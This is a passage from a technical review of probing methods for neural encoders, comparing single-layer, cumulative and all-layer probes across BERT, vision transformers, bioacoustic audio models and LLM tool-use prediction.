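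Even if the vector at "Wars" had lost the word "Star", the layer would still contain it, because the vector at the position of "Star" identifies that token and attention in later layers can fetch it from there. A second copy at "Wars" would add little, and the space may be more useful for representing what the two words mean together. A probe on both positions of the same layer could then find "Star" where a probe on "Wars" alone would miss it.

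In an encoder like BERT, attention works in both directions, so information about a word can move to any other position and return in a later layer. If probe accuracy at a word's position dips and then recovers, that is weaker evidence in BERT than in Gemma that the word's vector kept the information throughout. The vector may have lost the information in between while other positions in the layer still held it.

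### What remains of "discard"

There is little evidence that text models discard properties, in the sense that no method could recover them from a layer. For decoders, the theorem rules this out under idealised conditions. The theorem does not cover BERT, but all the probing results for BERT can be explained without erasure. Convolutional image classifiers very likely do lose some information, because many use ReLU, which maps every negative number to zero, and their later layers often output fewer numbers than they receive. Nobody has measured how much of that loss is beyond recovery.

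The word is accurate in the weaker sense that a given kind of probe, reading a given position, extracts less from the upper layers than from the lower ones. Tenney, Das and Pavlick's argument depends only on this weaker sense. Their probes read the vectors of particular words and phrases, so they miss a property that has moved elsewhere or become too complicated for them to read, even if the layer still contains it.

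The information that fades in upper layers also differs by property. For parts of speech in RoBERTa, the information predictable from the word alone fades, and a probe can recover it if it receives layer 0 along with the upper layer. For grammatical relations and sentiment in ELMo, layer 2 remains harder to read than layer 1 even when the probe also receives layer 0. To recover everything readable in the encoder, a probe may therefore need the intermediate layers too.

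## Probes that read a layer and all layers before it: BERT

If a probe needs layer 0 and some intermediate layers to recover everything readable about a word, one solution is to let it read all the layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick did this in their cumulative scoring of BERT. They used a series of probes, each reading one more layer than the last until the final probe read every layer, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score.

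### One weight per layer

Tenney, Das and Pavlick combined the layers by scalar mixing, a weighted sum that Peters and colleagues had introduced with ELMo. If h(ℓ) is a word's vector at layer ℓ, the probe receives

m = γ · [s(0)·h(0) + s(1)·h(1) + … + s(L)·h(L)]

The weights come from a softmax over learned numbers a(0) to a(L):

s(ℓ) = exp(a(ℓ)) / [exp(a(0)) + … + exp(a(L))]

The layer weights are all positive and add up to 1. The scale factor γ multiplies the whole mixture. Each task gets its own weights and scale factor, which the probe learns together with its classifier while BERT stays frozen.

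Peters and colleagues used the mixture to give practical systems better word vectors. Tenney, Das and Pavlick also used the weights as a measurement, on the reasoning that a layer with a higher weight contains more information about the task. They summarised the weights by their centre of gravity:

E_s = 0·s(0) + 1·s(1) + … + L·s(L)

Different sets of weights can have the same centre of gravity. With four layers above layer 0, the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 have a centre of gravity of 2, and so do five equal weights. The researchers therefore also reported how far the weights were from equal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the weights are equal and grows as they concentrate on a few layers.

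### From cumulative scores to an expected layer

The weights cannot show at which layer a label becomes predictable, because they are settings of the probe and not results on test examples. For this, Tenney, Das and Pavlick used cumulative scoring. Let P(ℓ) be a probe that mixes layers 0 to ℓ, with its own weights and its own classifier. The differential score is the gain from adding layer ℓ:

Δ(ℓ) = Score(P(ℓ)) − Score(P(ℓ−1))

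The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

E_Δ = [1·Δ(1) + 2·Δ(2) + … + L·Δ(L)] / [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L)]

The F1 scores in this example are invented.

| Layer ℓ | Probe on layer ℓ alone | Probe on layers 0 to ℓ | Gain Δ(ℓ) | ℓ × Δ(ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | | |
| 1 | 82 | 84 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 86 | 88 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 88 | 90 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 85 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
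| Total | | | 20 | 28 |

The expected layer is 28/20 = 1.4 because most of the improvement over layer 0 comes at layer 1, although layer 3 scores highest in a layer sweep. That score is two points below the best cumulative score, so in this example even the best single layer understates what a probe can read from the encoder.

The expected layer is roughly the layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly, counting only examples it got wrong using layer 0 alone. The formula excludes the 70 points the probe scores at layer 0, so a task can have a high expected layer even if most of its examples need no context.

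Adding a layer sometimes lowers a trained probe's score, even though it cannot hurt the best possible probe. Tenney, Das and Pavlick saw this particularly when they added the last one or two layers. They suggest that the probe overfits distracting features in the new layer. The drop reflects how well the probe learned from limited data. It cannot mean that the encoder lost information, because the mixture still includes every earlier layer.

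Falls in the cumulative score still affect the expected layer and, oddly, can lower it. If the last cumulative score in the example were 89 instead of 90, the gains would be 14, 4, 2 and −1, and the expected layer would drop from 1.4 to 24/19, or about 1.3. If the gains were 14, 0, 0 and −2, it would be 0.5, which is below the first layer that could contribute.

The measure is also sensitive to noise in the final score. Writing S(ℓ) for the score of P(ℓ), the formula can be rearranged as

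E_Δ = {[S(L) − S(0)] + [S(L) − S(1)] + … + [S(L) − S(L−1)]} / [S(L) − S(0)]

The final score S(L) appears in every term. Suppose a 24-layer encoder gains 10 points in total and has an expected layer of 4. A half-point error in the final score moves the expected layer to 5.0 if the score is too high and to 2.9 if it is too low. With a total gain of only 5 points, the same errors give 5.8 and 1.8. Small differences in expected layer between two tasks therefore mean little unless the researchers have repeated the training several times.

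### The order of tasks in BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick applied both measures to BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and BERT-large, which has 24. In each of eight English labelling tasks, the probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label.

| Task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on |
| Constituents | what kind of phrase a run of words forms |
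| Dependencies | the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject |
| Entities | whether a name belongs to a person, an organisation and so on |
| Semantic roles | who did what to whom |
| Coreference | whether two expressions refer to the same thing |
| Semantic proto-roles | properties of a participant, such as whether it acted on purpose |
| Relations | how two things are connected, such as an object and its destination |

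The tasks appeared in the order in which traditional language software handled them, with parts of speech first, then parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. The general order was the same in both models.

In BERT-large, scores on many tasks rose most in layers 1 to 7. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute this to probes guessing many examples from shallow statistics, so that only the hard ones need deeper layers. The mixing weights, however, were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They fell on relatively few layers for syntactic tasks but were almost equal across layers for relations and semantic proto-roles, where scores improved gradually through nearly the whole network.

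These last two tasks seem to best support the idea that information spreads across layers. But Tenney, Das and Pavlick did not train single-layer probes for comparison, so the experiment does not measure how much such a probe would have missed. If the upper layers kept all the information that a probe could read from the lower ones, a probe on a late layer would do just as well.

The order also describes averages over many examples. A poster by Tenney and colleagues traces two sentences through the layers. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity probe first labelled "toronto" as a place, then switched to an organisation (the sports team) between layers 3 and 7. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probe had already identified Toronto as the one being beaten. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date, then switched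 to a proper noun at layers 3 to 5 and an organisation at layers 4 to 5. In both sentences, a label that is supposed to be settled early changed after one that is supposed to come later had begun to form.

### Why the weights sit higher than the gains

The two measures disagree by several layers in BERT-large, and residual connections explain much of the gap. With each layer's vector written as the running sum h(0) + F(1) + … + F(ℓ), and leaving out the scale factor, the mixture is

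m = h(0) + t(1)·F(1) + … + t(L)·F(L), where t(k) = s(k) + s(k+1) + … + s(L)

The probe multiplies layer k's contribution by t(k), the combined weight of layer k and every layer above it. All the weights are positive, so t(k) falls as k rises, and layer 3's contribution always gets more weight than layer 15's. To use information from layer 15 at full strength, a probe must put nearly all its weight on layer 15 or higher, even if layer 1 already provides enough information to decide nine examples out of ten.

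The gains therefore show where most examples become predictable, while the weights tend to follow the highest layer that still helps. This agrees with Tenney, Das and Pavlick's observation that the largest weights fell on or just after the highest layers that improved the score. The derivation is only approximate for BERT because BERT rescales its vectors after each addition.

Layer 15 may therefore get a large weight mainly because it passes on what layers 1 to 14 added, even if it did not contribute most itself. Neighbouring layers also share most of their content, so moving weight from layer 12 to layer 13 may hardly change the probe's predictions. The training loss is then nearly the same for either split, and the learned weights can depend on their random starting values.

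The length of the vectors also distorts the mixing weights. Toshniwal and colleagues (2020) concluded from these weights that XLNet relies heavily on its layer-0 vectors for coreference, but Fayyaz and colleagues point out that the large weight may only make up for how short those vectors are. This objection is weaker for BERT, whose vectors are much more even in length, though Fayyaz and colleagues warn that small differences might still matter.

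Researchers can correct for length by normalising each layer's vectors before mixing them, as Fayyaz and colleagues did in an appendix. Peters and colleagues had already found that normalising ELMo's layers sometimes helped, because the layers' activations were distributed differently. Normalising doesn't address the overlap between layers or stop features of different layers from interfering with each other in the sum. Because of this interference, a layer can get a low weight even if it has a very readable feature.

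Speech research provides good evidence that the weights are a poor guide to individual layers. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 15 speech tasks, each with its own learned mixture of a frozen encoder's layers. The weights did not accurately reflect how well each layer performed alone, and the best layer did not always have the largest weight. The paper concludes that layer weights are unreliable for interpreting how information flows through a model. Some mismatch is expected, because a layer that performs poorly alone may supply what the others lack. But the mismatch shows that a weight does not simply measure how much information a layer contains.

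Fayyaz and colleagues avoided weights in their main comparison and instead calculated a centre of gravity from each layer's compression score. This has a different drawback, because every layer scores fairly high and the average always falls near the middle. On their scores for grammatical dependencies, BERT peaks at layer 8 and XLNet at layer 6, but their centres of gravity are 6.5 and 6.1. A twelve-layer model with equal scores at every layer would have a centre of 6. Cumulative gains avoid this problem because a layer that adds nothing does not affect the average.

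### Single-layer and cumulative probes compared in Dutch

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) made the comparison missing from the 2019 study. They studied BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and a multilingual BERT trained on 104 languages. For every layer, they trained both a single-layer probe and a cumulative one on six Dutch datasets covering parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference.

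Sometimes the single-layer score fell from one layer to the next while the cumulative score rose, which is the pattern the argument about spreading predicts. The new layer must have made some information easier to read, since the cumulative score rose, and other information harder to read, since the single-layer score fell. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the encoder sacrifices some information to make room for more.

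This is the most direct evidence for the premise among the studies of BERT, but the effects are probably small. On the entity task, accuracy ranged only from 97.9 to 99.1 percent. A cumulative probe may also improve because summing several layers averages out noise, even if the added layer contains no new information. The cumulative scores sometimes fell in the later layers, as they had in English.

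De Vries and colleagues then examined which words the single-layer probes got wrong. They had 26 of these probes for part-of-speech tagging, one for each layer of the two models, counting layer 0. For 85 percent of the test words, all 26 probes gave the correct tag. The choice of layer makes no difference for these words, so any benefit from combining layers has to come from the other 1,720.

Among those words, the trend across layers depended on the tag. Scores for closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, mostly rose for about six layers and then stayed level. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in the later layers, and the probes increasingly confused nouns with adjectives. Scores for verbs kept improving for longer than those for nouns. The average for all tags therefore hides the fact that a later layer can be better for verbs and worse for adjectives.

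The probes tagged some words correctly in the lower and upper layers but not in between. With BERTje, they correctly tagged "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as an adjective in the lowest layers, mistook it for a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and were right again afterwards. One word is weak evidence, because each layer's probe is trained separately and the probes may differ by chance on borderline cases. De Vries and colleagues nevertheless advise against using only the best layer when BERT stays frozen, and recommend combining several or all layers.

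### The length of the examples

Tenney, Das and Pavlick compared tasks whose examples differ in more than their linguistic level. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) looked at one of these other differences, how much text each prediction spans. The span is the length of the name for an entity and the distance between the two words for a grammatical relation.

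They repeated the cumulative scoring on the 12-layer BERT for seven of the eight tasks, leaving out part-of-speech tagging, and confirmed the original measurements. They then calculated the expected layer separately for examples of different lengths. For dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

Differences in length can reverse the order of two tasks. Within every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But if all the dependencies spanned more than eight words and all the entities spanned three to five, dependencies would appear to come later. Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by changing the mix of lengths in each task.

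The data still exclude most of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks, and many of the 196 that remain need mixtures of lengths that no real dataset would have. More worryingly, giving two tasks the same mixture of lengths, taken from one of the real datasets, changed the gap between their expected layers by as much as 1.24 layers and in some cases reversed their order. The apparent progression from syntax to meaning was therefore partly due to longer examples in the later tasks.

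To solve this problem, Slobodkin and colleagues recommend plotting the expected layer separately for each range of lengths. The problem does not affect the argument against single-layer probes, because that argument does not depend on the order of the tasks.

### Depth or dispersion

Niu, Lu and Penn, in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), raised a more basic objection to the expected layer. They tested how closely the published results for BERT-large followed the traditional order of the eight tasks. The correlation was 0.93 for the expected layer but only 0.32 for the centre of gravity, a value that could easily have arisen by chance.

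But the order of the tasks was almost as strongly correlated with how evenly the gains were spread over the layers. For every task, the largest gain from adding a single layer came within the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it came at layer 1. So BERT starts early on the "late" tasks too, but keeps improving on them for longer.

These two things are hard to separate because of how the expected layer is calculated. Gains spread evenly over 24 layers give an expected layer of 12.5, whichever layer is most important to the model. A task with most of its gain in the first few layers gets a much lower number. Since all the tasks have their largest gains early, a high expected layer mostly indicates a long tail of later gains. The centre of gravity fits the traditional order poorly for a related reason. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a centre of 12, so tasks with almost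 equal weights, such as relations and proto-roles, end up near the middle.

Niu and colleagues conclude that the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly. This seems fair, and it weakens the idea of a pipeline. If anything, though, it strengthens the case for reading several layers, since we would expect gains to be spread out if no single layer completes the task.

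They also call averaging layer numbers a statistical fallacy, because the numbers give only an order, like places in a race. This is too strict, because a layer number is also a count of the computation steps BERT has carried out. But an average can mislead. If half of the gain came at layer 1 and half at layer 23, the expected layer would be 12, where there was no gain. Reporting the gain at every layer avoids this.

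Their own probe, GridLoc, learns weights for both the layers and the positions in a sentence, and these weights can differ between sentences. They trained it on ten tasks with 20 random seeds, the numbers that determine a probe's starting weights. On the task of detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the layer with the highest weight varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.2 layers in one run and 0.8 in another that differed only in the seed.

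The weights for positions were much more stable. For nearly every task, the probe concentrated its weight on the same linguistically relevant word at every layer, such as the verb or its ending when predicting tense. The exception was a task about the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, where the weight on prepositions peaked at layer 3.2 on average and the weight on nouns at layer 7.3.

Niu and colleagues see the unstable layer weights as a reason to look beyond layers when explaining BERT, but the instability may come from the weights themselves. GridLoc's layer weights are also softmax weights on overlapping vectors, so shifting weight between two neighbouring layers may barely change the training loss. The experiment also used different tasks from the 2019 study and did not repeat its cumulative scoring, so it does not show how much the expected layer varies between runs.

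### Gains over the layer below

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured gains in another way. They adapted conditional probing so that the baseline for each layer is the layer directly below it:

Gain(ℓ) = Accuracy([layer ℓ; layer ℓ−1]) − Accuracy(layer ℓ−1)

The brackets again mean the two vectors are joined end to end. Kunz and Kuhlmann applied this to seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language. One pair of tasks separated words that have their most frequent part of speech from words that do not, as when "play" is a noun in a text where it is usually a verb. The other pair involved predicting the position of a word's grammatical head and the position of that head's head. The table gives averages over the seven models.

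| What the probe predicts | Best layer in a sweep | Layer with the largest gain | Share of all gains from layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Part of speech, less frequent tag | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Position of the head | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Position of the head's head | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

The sweeps peak at around layers 4 to 7, but most of the gains come in the first three layers. This is most striking for less frequent tags, which need context. The sweep peaks later for them than for frequent tags, yet their largest gain comes earlier. The first layer that can use context resolves many of them, and later layers add small improvements.

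The method can overstate the gains from late layers. When calculating shares, Kunz and Kuhlmann set negative gains to zero, so random errors can only add to a layer's share. The method also treats information as new if it fades at one layer and returns at the next, a limitation they acknowledge. Cumulative scoring is less prone to this error because its probes can still read the layer where the information first appeared. Both effects would make the early layers look less important than they are, so the finding that early layers dominate is fairly secure.

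The details are less certain. Layer 1 accounted for 39 percent of the gains for frequent tags in the Hebrew model and none of them in the German model. The models differ in training data as well as language, and Kunz and Kuhlmann do not try to explain the differences. They conclude that the results are not robust across models, which is a good reason not to assume that a layer number from the English BERT applies to another encoder.

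### Cumulative scoring since 2025

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) observes that researchers have rarely extended this line of work beyond BERT. But scalar mixing is still in use. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), for example, compares an ELMo-style mixture of all layers with a method that chooses one layer without labels.

*Derivational Probing* (2025), the closest recent successor to the 2019 study, applies the expected layer to parts of a sentence's grammatical tree. The probe for layer ℓ again reads a mixture of layers 0 to ℓ. It learns a linear map B so that the distance between two words' mixed vectors, ‖B·m(i) − B·m(j)‖, approximates the number of steps between those words in the tree. An algorithm then rebuilds the tree by linking the closest words, and the score is the share of links that match the correct tree.

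The experiment used 50,000 single-clause sentences and five random seeds. In both sizes of BERT, links inside short phrases, such as the subject's noun phrase, had lower expected layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. So BERT seems to assemble phrases first and then join them to the verb. In two sizes of GPT-2, a decoder, the two kinds of link had similar expected layers.

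The objection about length applies to the BERT result, because a link from the verb to the head of its subject often spans more words than a link inside the subject, and the comparison does not control for distance. The paper also reports that BERT-base tended to fail at subject–verb agreement when it linked the verb too early, and BERT-large when it did so too late. But the models made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 sentences, too few to support opposite explanations for the two sizes.

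Earlier work had found that the score for grammatical trees peaks in BERT's middle layers and then declines. With cumulative mixtures, the score levelled off around the middle layers instead, which *Derivational Probing* attributes to averaging over the layers. A probe that keeps access to the middle layers loses nothing when the upper layers become harder to read. The upper layers also added almost nothing the probe could use, so for this property a single well-chosen middle layer may serve nearly as well as the whole stack.

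## Trials of all-layer probes against one-layer probes in vision, sound and language

Researchers working on image, sound and language models have mostly used all-layer probes to improve predictions, and less often to find out where a property appears. Their results still bear on whether information is spread across layers, but how strongly depends on the baseline. Most trials compare the all-layer probe only with a probe on the last layer. A lead over that baseline may come entirely from one good middle layer, which a layer sweep would also have found. A lead over the best single layer is much better evidence that the layers complement each other.

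### How attentive layer fusion works

Image researchers were already combining layers by 2022, when Evci and colleagues published Head2Toe, which selects features from all the layers of a frozen network and trains a linear classifier on them. The DINOv2 team concatenated the CLS vectors of several of the last layers. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) object that simple concatenation produces very long inputs and adapts poorly to different tasks, so they combine the layers with attention instead. In the ICML version of the paper, *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*, they call the method attentive layer fusion.

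Attentive layer fusion takes the CLS vector and the average of the image-patch vectors from each layer of a vision transformer, so a 12-layer encoder supplies 24 vectors. Ciernik and colleagues scale these vectors to the same length, which removes one of the distortions that affect scalar mixing.

The probe then has to decide how much of each summary vector to use. It learns a query q, which is a list of numbers that stays the same for every picture. It also learns two matrices, which turn each summary vector h(i) into a key k(i) and a value v(i). The weight of vector i depends on how well its key matches the query:

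a(i) = exp(q·k(i)/√d) / [exp(q·k(1)/√d) + exp(q·k(2)/√d) + …]

Here d is the length of the keys. The output is the weighted sum of the values, a(1)·v(1) + a(2)·v(2) + …. With only three summary vectors, scaled matches with the query of 2, 1 and 0 would give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The probe does this several times in parallel, with different matrices for each copy, called a head. It joins the heads' outputs, multiplies them by one more matrix and passes the result to a linear classifier. The matrices and the classifier are trained together on the labelled pictures, while the encoder stays frozen.

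Scalar mixing gives each layer one weight per task. In attentive layer fusion, each head can weight the layers differently, and the weights can vary between images because the keys are computed from the image. Within a head, all layers share one value matrix, so their features can interfere when summed. But a head that puts nearly all its weight on one layer in effect has a matrix for that layer alone. This may be why the number of heads matters. Ciernik and colleagues tested 4, 8 and 24 heads on eight datasets and found that 24 worked best for 24 summary vectors.

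### Nine image encoders and 20 datasets

Ciernik and colleagues tested three sizes each of DINOv2, CLIP (which learns to match images with captions) and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs. The baseline was a linear probe on the last layer's CLS vector. They scored each probe by balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy over the categories so that common categories do not dominate the score.

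The table shows the baseline's accuracy in percent and the other probes' gains over it in percentage points, averaged over the nine encoders. All the probes use attention except the linear probe on the concatenated layers.

| Dataset | Baseline | Last layer, two summary vectors | Last layer, all positions | All layers, concatenated | All layers, attentive fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (common objects and animals) | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
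| Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 94.0 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| Country-211 (where a photograph was taken) | 21.5 | +1.4 | −0.8 | +3.3 | +5.0 |
| Diabetic Retinopathy (eye scans) | 45.8 | +1.9 | +1.9 | +5.9 | +6.9 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 71.5 | +4.7 | +18.0 | +8.8 | +13.5 |
| SVHN (digits in house numbers) | 56.1 | +7.4 | +30.3 | +24.4 | +27.3 |
| Average of all 20 datasets | 75.7 | +1.8 | +5.3 | +3.8 | +5.5 |

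The average gain from attentive fusion was 5.54 points. The gain was 27 points on SVHN and almost zero on STL-10, where the baseline was less than one point below the maximum score.

The extra layers account for about 3.7 points of the 5.54-point gain, since the same kind of attention probe gained 1.84 points when it read only the last layer's two summary vectors. Probe size cannot explain those 3.7 points, because the number of weights in this probe does not depend on the number of layers. Linear probes gained about 2.5 points when they read the two summary vectors from every layer instead of only the last.

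Concatenation was less reliable, losing 2.0 points on Pets, 1.6 on a dataset of aircraft models and 0.9 on one of car models. These datasets have few pictures for each category. Pets has 2,944 training pictures of 37 breeds, while concatenating the summary vectors of a 12-layer base model gives the classifier 18,432 numbers per picture. The classifier evidently did not learn to ignore the unneeded ones. Attentive fusion gained on all three datasets, slightly on Pets and by more than six points on the aircraft and cars.

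Larger encoders did not consistently gain less from probing their inner layers, so these results give no sign that scale alone gathers everything useful into the last CLS vector. Among the CLIP models, the largest gained least. For DINOv2, the gain grew with size and reached 6.0 points in the largest version. The supervised transformers gained most at the middle size.

The attention weights varied more between datasets than between encoder sizes. For ordinary photographs, such as those in Pets, the probes put most weight on the last few layers. For satellite pictures and facial expressions, they relied more on the averaged patch vectors of intermediate layers. These weights share some weaknesses with mixing weights, but the pattern agrees with the gains. Those were larger on satellite pictures (4.4 points on EuroSAT) and faces (10.1 points) than on Pets.

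### Other layers or other positions?

On SVHN, a probe that read the CLS vector and every patch vector of the last layer gained 30.3 points, more than attentive fusion did. So at least for this dataset, the baseline failed mainly because it read only one of a few hundred vectors. A probe could find much of the missing information in the last layer's other vectors, without reading earlier layers.

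In image research, a "last-layer probe" usually uses only one summary vector from the last layer, which affects how the headline figure should be read. When such a probe does badly, it understates what the layer represents as well as what the whole encoder represents. The language-model probes that could no longer recover "Star" at the token "Wars" are a similar case.

Across all 20 datasets, using all positions of the last layer gained 5.3 points on average, and using the summary vectors of all layers gained 5.5. Ciernik and colleagues stress that their all-layer method is more consistent, and it did better on 14 of the datasets. The other six include datasets of road signs, house numbers, aircraft and cars, where small details decide the category and averaging over patches can blur them.

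On datasets such as Country-211, which seem to give the strongest evidence for using other layers, attentive fusion gained 5.0 points and the all-position probe lost 0.8. Part of that difference comes from poor training of the all-position probe. It also receives the CLS vector, so a well-trained one should hardly do worse than the baseline. Its lower score shows that it did not learn to use the last layer well, so we can't tell how much a better-trained probe would have found there.

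A more useful comparison gives the probe every position and then adds layers. Ciernik and colleagues did this on four datasets with four base-size encoders. Their hybrid probe read every position in layers 3, 6 and 9 and in the last layer, a total of 1,028 vectors for DINOv2 and 788 for the others. It beat both the all-position probe on the last layer and attentive fusion of the summary vectors. The improvement was modest on EuroSAT and on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, and large on road signs. The other layers therefore added something that this kind of probe did not get from the last layer, even with access to every position.

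The fourth encoder in this experiment was MAE, which never uses its CLS vector in training. Attentive fusion gained 22.4 points at the base size and 24.7 at the large size over a probe on the last layer's averaged patch vector. These gains are the largest in the study, but they are weak evidence for reading many layers, because the all-position probe on the last layer did better still on most datasets, and attentive fusion beat it on only two. MAE seems to keep its information spread across the patches even in the last layer, so a single average summarizes that layer poorly.

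### Image probes against the best single layer

On the same four datasets, Ciernik and colleagues also trained separate probes on each layer of the base-size encoders, which gives the most important comparison for the argument about spreading. Some of these probes were linear and read either the CLS vector or the averaged patch vector. Others used attention over all the layer's positions.

Attentive fusion did better than linear probes on any single layer. More surprisingly, it often did better than the best single-layer attention probe, although it read only two vectors from each layer and the single-layer probe read a few hundred from its one layer. Both kinds of attention probe have the same number of weights. The best single layer was chosen by its test score, so the comparison, if anything, favors the single-layer probe. For these datasets, this is good evidence that different useful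 information can be read from different layers.

Road signs and MAE were the exceptions. For road signs, single-layer scores were highest in fairly shallow layers, where a probe that could see every patch did better than fusion of the summary vectors. Ciernik and colleagues attribute this to small local details that neither the CLS vector nor the average preserves. Because shallow layers scored highest, the hybrid probe's large improvement over the last layer on road signs may come more from reading layers 3 and 6 than from combining layers.

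*Revealing Task-Dependent Layer Relevance via Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion* (2026), a companion paper at the ICLR conference, also concludes that intermediate layers encode distinct, complementary features, because they often score well even though their vectors have low similarity to the final layer's. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, the similarity measure compares which pictures lie close together at each layer. On road signs and satellite pictures, some of the layers around 6 to 8 scored highest, well before the layers whose vectors resemble the final ones.

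Two layers with low similarity could complement each other, but they don't necessarily. They can arrange pictures quite differently while their probes succeed and fail on the same ones, in which case combining the layers would gain nothing. Finding out whether they complement each other requires training a joint probe, as the four-dataset comparison does.

### Animal sounds

Bioacoustics researchers study the sounds animals make, and they use audio encoders to recognise species or individual animals. Their benchmarks typically put a linear probe on the encoder's final layer. In *Multi-Layer Attentive Probing Improves Transfer of Audio Representations for Bioacoustics* (2026), Miron, Robinson and colleagues at the Earth Species Project tested whether this is a fair way to compare encoders.

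Miron and colleagues froze seven encoders, six transformers and a convolutional network called EfficientNet. They ran linear and attention probes on the last layer and on all layers. The all-layer probes first combined the layers by scalar mixing. The linear probes averaged over time, while the attention probes weighted the moments of a recording, so "attention" here means something different than in attentive layer fusion.

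The tasks came from two collections, BEANS and BirdSet. BEANS covers a wide range of animals, and its tasks include telling individual bats apart, naming dog breeds and mosquito species, and detecting gibbon calls. BirdSet involves detecting bird species. Each of its training recordings features one species fairly clearly, while its test recordings are noisy soundscapes with several species.

Probing all layers instead of only the last raised the transformers' scores by around 0.08 on BEANS and 0.03 on BirdSet. EfficientNet gained 0.09 on BEANS and 0.02 on BirdSet. Scores rose for every encoder and with both kinds of probe. For classification, the score is accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, so a gain of 0.08 is 8 percentage points. For detection, it is mean average precision, which is higher when a probe ranks recordings that contain a species above those that do not.

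Each transformer's attention probe had about 2.4 million weights, whether it read one layer or all of them. EfficientNet's layers have different shapes, so its probe needs extra components to bring them to a common size. Its all-layer attention probe had 41 million weights, while the encoder has 5.3 million, so it is hard to say how much of the result is due to the encoder.

The smaller gains on BirdSet fit the explanation that upper layers specialise in their training task. Most of the animal recordings used to train these encoders were of birds, so the last layer was already fairly suitable for bird species. The mixing weights also fit this explanation. In the supervised encoders, which had learned to name species, the highest layer got a weight of 0.18 on the bird task in BEANS, compared with about 0.1 if all layers were weighted equally. The weights were more even for mammals. The two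 benchmarks differ in scoring and recordings as well as animals, so specialisation may not explain all of the difference in gains.

Miron and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks may misrepresent the quality of encoders by relying on the last layer, and their results support this. They also observe that no single layer is best for all the datasets, and suggest that one probe that reads all the layers may be better than a separate probe for each. This is sensible in practice, but they compared the all-layer probes only with the last layer, so their results are less informative about whether any one layer would have been enough. For a given dataset, the best middle layer might have done equally well.

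They also trained each probe for 50 rounds, instead of the 900 in their earlier study, because they had many more probes to train. The linear last-layer probe scored slightly lower than before. The shorter training affects the absolute scores more than the comparison, since all the probes had the same number of rounds.

### Speech benchmarks and the ranking of encoders

Speech researchers had adopted all-layer probes several years earlier. SUPERB, a 2021 benchmark, uses a separate weighted mix of an encoder's layers for each task. Yang and colleagues found these weights to be a poor guide to how well single layers perform, but mixing layers avoids penalising an encoder just because its last layer suits a task badly.

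Reading every layer removes one source of unfairness, but the comparison still depends on the probe in other ways. Miron and colleagues cite several speech studies in which the ranking of encoders changed dramatically with the design of the probe. One of the works they cite, by Zaiem and colleagues (2025), argues for larger probes in speech benchmarks. When a benchmark already mixes all the layers, as SUPERB does, a change in its ranking must come from the rest of the probe.

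The same thing happens with images. Ciernik and colleagues used three probes to measure the accuracy of three base-size encoders on road signs, and the table shows their results.

| Probe | CLIP | DINOv2 | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, CLS vector, linear | 76% | 69% | 64% |
| All layers, attentive fusion | 87% | 84% | 83% |
| Last layer, all positions, attention | 89% | 92% | 85% |

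With the usual linear probe, CLIP scores seven points higher than DINOv2 on road signs and so seems to represent them better. Attentive fusion narrows the gap to three points, and DINOv2 scores higher when the probe uses all the positions of the last layer. CLIP's CLS vector was the better summary for this task, but this doesn't show that CLIP as a whole represents road signs better. In this comparison, the choice of positions affected the ranking more than the choice of layers.

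### Whether a language model needs a tool

The recent trials on language models test decoders, and they mostly probe for facts about the model's own future output. In each trial, the probe reads the concatenated vectors from the layers at one position, usually the end of the prompt, so the effect of adding layers is not mixed with the effect of adding positions.

Many language models can call tools such as a calculator or a search engine, but they often call them when they could have answered directly. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could predict that a model will need a tool before the model writes anything. They built tasks that range from very easy to practically impossible without one. An easy arithmetic task is 20 + 20, and a hard one is multiplying numbers in the trillions. In other tasks, the model must answer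 factual questions, some about invented events it cannot have read about, or trace the steps of a computer program.

The researchers labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. The label depends on the model, so the same sum can need a calculator for one model and not for another. They then ran each prompt through the model, joined the last-position vectors from every layer end to end, and fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe for yes-or-no labels, to the result. They trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250 others.

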